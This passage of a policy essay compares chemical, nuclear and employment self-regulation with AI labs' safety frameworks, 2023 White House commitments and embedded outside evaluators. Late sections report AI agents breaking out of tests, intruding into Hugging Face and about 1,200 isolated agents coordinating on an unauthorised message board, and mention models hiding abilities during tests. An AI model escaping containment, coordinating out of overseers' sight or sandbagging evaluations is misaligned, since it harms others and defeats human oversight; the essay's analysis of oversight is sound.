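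The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is very uncertain, but both estimates favour the programme.

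This may be because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a shared code works best where companies already have a reason to act and mainly lack know-how. AI labs would then be quicker to keep promises about protecting their model weights than promises about preventing harm to people who never use their products.

Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up its programme. Dirty companies could share in this protection by joining, without cleaning up, which may be why so many of them were members.

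The industry also tried outside inspection. After the study by King and Lenox appeared, an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

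That result is discouraging for anyone who hopes auditors alone will make promises reliable. Perhaps the certifiers mostly checked whether a company had the right management system, which a heavily polluting plant can also have. Responsible Care still exists, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members, and King and Lenox showed why that comparison matters.

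### When companies keep their promises

Some voluntary programmes have done better. The EPA (2016) reviewed the research on American programmes and called the evidence mixed. In one, participants cut toxic emissions more than other companies did but missed the programme's overall goals.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out which of those that had committed to regulating themselves then improved their compliance. Companies were more likely to improve when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were significantly less likely to keep their commitment.

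Surveillance may have helped when threats didn't because a company that makes a promise to escape punishment has got what it wanted once the threat goes away. After that, only continued inspection gives it a reason to do more. Ayres and Braithwaite similarly warned that regulators who rely mainly on punishment destroy goodwill. The labs that signed the White House accord in September 2026 did so three months after the government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. If they behave like the plants in this study, the promises they made out of fear will be the weakest unless officials keep checking.

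The American nuclear industry's programme had stronger enforcement. Its members also set their own standards, but an industry body inspected them, and a federal regulator could close a plant. King and Lenox report that the industry body twice passed its own assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. They conclude that self-regulation probably needs explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know what is happening inside a company but have no stake in its reputation.

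### When judges accept the paperwork

A company may satisfy the law by producing good documents without changing its conduct. The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed a theory of how this happens by studying American laws against workplace discrimination. Congress banned discrimination without specifying what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations, which became the accepted signs of a fair employer. Judges then began to treat them as evidence that the employer hadn't discriminated.

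To test this, *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' procedures over the period. They were most likely to defer when the worker suing had little power, and when the case depended on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* reports that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures without examining them. Employers with good procedures may also discriminate less and deserve to win more often, so this doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. But the pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so simple pro-business bias is unlikely to explain it.

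The same thing could happen with a duty to protect model weights. A law might require "adequate" security without defining it. The large labs would publish security policies, consultants would sell similar ones to smaller companies, and a code of practice would describe the usual contents. A few years later, a judge who can't assess the security itself might ask only whether the lab had such a policy. Model safety is at least as hard to observe as an employer's motives, and a person harmed by a model will usually have less money and information than the lab. Edelman and her co-authors found that judges deferred most under these conditions.

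Regulators have an advantage over those judges because they can test a model and examine records themselves. The AI Office can demand access to both, but this helps only if it has the staff to use what it gets. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Short and Toffel's results suggest that they are effective when someone with authority keeps checking what companies do in practice.

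### Scoring the promises of 2023

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including outside testing of models, protection of model weights and public reporting. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and uses each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 to look for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on 76%. The whole team settled the disagreements.

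The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored lowest (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would want to tell customers anyway, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements.

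Protecting model weights had the lowest average, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats. Some of the zeros are hard to blame on the companies, since Meta gives away the weights of many of its models and several others mostly don't build their own.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can be more or less than what they did. A lab with excellent security may describe it vaguely to avoid helping thieves, and the companies had promised to secure their weights but not to publish how. Wang and her colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its messaging services prevents the detection of abuse.

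The researchers also couldn't tell whether a promise had changed anything. The companies that signed first scored 69% on average, and those that signed two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and her colleagues suspect that the first group's businesses already fitted the commitments better. In that case, companies earned high scores partly by promising to do what they were already doing. In Responsible Care, by contrast, the dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Wang and her colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as evidence and require each company to report what it has changed.

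### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

California and the European Union now require the largest developers to write down how they manage serious risks. California's SB 53 makes them publish a framework, which must also cover models they use only internally, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A company that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined. Signatories to the European code must give their frameworks to the AI Office.

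OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices fit these laws (OpenAI, 2026). The company says the document is both the framework that California requires and a public summary of the one that the European code requires. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its most serious risks, and says this framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

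Marchetti points out in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that the framework came five months after SB 53 took effect and about ten weeks before European enforcement began. It was early only in relation to European enforcement, because the European duties had applied since August 2025. The table matches three of the framework's subjects, as listed by AESOP Academy (2026), with the rules they address.

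| Subject in OpenAI's framework | Rule it answers | What no outsider has publicly verified |
|---|---|---|
| Four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control | The European code names the same four | Whether OpenAI tests for manipulation as thoroughly as for the others |
| Security | The code has a commitment on security, and SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights | Whether the protection would stop a capable thief |
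| Incident response | Both require developers to report serious incidents | Whether OpenAI reports incidents that nobody outside has noticed |

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation risk shows how a rule can change a document. Marchetti writes that the company dropped manipulation from the risk categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The European code named it as a risk that developers must assess, over Microsoft's objection, and it appears in OpenAI's 2026 document. The code almost certainly brought it back, but it may not have changed what OpenAI's engineers do, because the company could have met the requirement by describing tests it already ran.

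Five days after the framework came out, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules that would write SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. That may be good policy, but it is also a clear example of a company asking for rules it has already prepared for.

Outsiders can assess such documents even when they can't see inside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that regulators can use public assessments to find both frameworks that fall short of the law and gaps in the law itself. If every developer's framework has the same gap, it may be because nobody has yet invented a method to fill it. In that case, stricter documentation requirements wouldn't help much.

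Testing has limits too. Developers usually argue that a model is safe because tests show that it can't do something dangerous. This argument fails once a model can do that thing, and it is weak if the model can hide its abilities during a test. *Position* (2026) goes further and argues that tests of a model's behaviour can't verify the safety claims that governments now ask for. An auditor who confirmed that OpenAI had run every test in its framework would therefore have shown that the company kept its word, but not that the model was safe.

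### What the break-ins showed

In the summer of 2026, models broke out of tests at several labs. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, less than ten weeks after OpenAI had published a framework that covered loss of control. There are at least three possible explanations other than the framework being worthless. It may have said too little about containing a model during a test, which would call for a better document. It may have described good precautions that staff didn't follow, which would call for inspections. Or staff may have followed good precautions that weren't good enough for models of that ability, which would call for research.

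An outsider with only the framework can't tell which explanation is right. A single incident also doesn't show whether preparation reduced the risk, because nobody knows how many break-ins would have happened without it. The incident weakens one common defence of published frameworks, that they let the public know how a lab will behave. It also suggests that frameworks should cover tests as thoroughly as public releases, because the damage happened before any customer had access.

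The incident may also test Edelman's theory. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide how much weight to give a company's written procedures that didn't prevent the harm.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Two labs have since let outsiders work inside them. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its employees. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

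In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators with this kind of access can learn things that a framework can't show. METR investigated after the Hugging Face break-in and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. An evaluator already inside the company could look for activity like this before it causes harm. They could also check whether staff follow the framework, which the published scores and assessments don't do.

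The agreed scopes at OpenAI may be a weakness. An assessor who examines how a model reasons might never see how engineers isolate it during a test, and the four groups could miss something that none of them is responsible for checking. The company could address this by publishing the scopes so that outsiders could look for gaps. Delays could also make the reports less useful. If a lab replaces its models every few months, a report that comes out three months late may describe a model that few people still use.

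The evaluators' independence is harder to judge. Each lab chose its outside evaluators and presumably could stop inviting them. METR now works inside both companies, so it can notice when one does something better than the other, but it also has more to lose from offending either. Apollo Research published a study with OpenAI in July 2026, and co-authors may find it awkward to criticise each other. Beim's account of the New York Fed suggests that the greater danger is that evaluators gradually come to depend on good relations for their information. The right to publish without a veto is a real protection against that, and a stronger one than Huawei's British inspectors or the accord's auditors are known to have against the companies that pay them.

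In King and Lenox's terms, these evaluators are informed outsiders who can't impose sanctions. They can embarrass a lab but can't order it to do anything. The nuclear industry's inspectors couldn't give orders either, but they could take their findings to a regulator that could. The equivalent here would be for METR and the others to send the AI Office or an American agency their full reports, including what the lab has redacted from the public version. Labs might then tell the evaluators less, the same trade-off Ayres and Braithwaite's third party faces. That trade-off would be easier to accept if officials received only findings about serious and uncorrected risks.

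### Do documents lead to better conduct?

Defenders of early compliance can reply that it is unfair to judge a framework by its first year, because better conduct comes later. A company has to write a procedure before its staff can follow it, and a written rule gives a worried engineer something to point to when a manager wants to skip a test.

Responsible Care's record on pollution weakens the argument that preparing early makes companies safer. Members had written policies from 1990, but researchers who examined the results in 1996 and 2001 found no sign that members' plants were catching up. Certification should have helped, but it had made no measurable difference by 2010.

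Better evidence in favour comes from laws that required plans. In the 1990s, 14 American states made plants that used toxic chemicals review their processes and set their own goals for reducing risk. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants and found that those subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others. Written plans can therefore change conduct even when the law sets no target.

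The difference may be that every plant covered by these laws had to plan, so having a plan didn't set a company apart. Planning also makes managers look for waste, and cutting waste often saves money. Some AI safety work is similar. A lab that writes down who can reach its model weights may find that hundreds of people don't need access, and removing their access costs almost nothing. But a plan to delay a profitable release won't pay for itself, so the lab needs an outside reason to keep to it.

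The fine California imposes on labs that break their own frameworks provides such a reason, but it also encourages vague writing. It is much easier to show that a lab broke a promise of four weeks of outside testing before every release than a promise of "appropriate" testing. Successive versions of the same framework should become more specific if the documents lead to better conduct, and vaguer if lawyers are mostly protecting the company. Anyone can check this by comparing the published versions.

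Researchers will need better data to check how labs actually behave. King and Lenox could do their study because the law made every large chemical plant report the same kind of emissions each year, whether or not it belonged to the programme. Incident reports under SB 53 and the European code could eventually provide similar data on AI labs. Researchers would have to interpret these reports carefully, because a lab that watches its models closely will find and report more incidents than a careless one, and so will look less safe for a few years.
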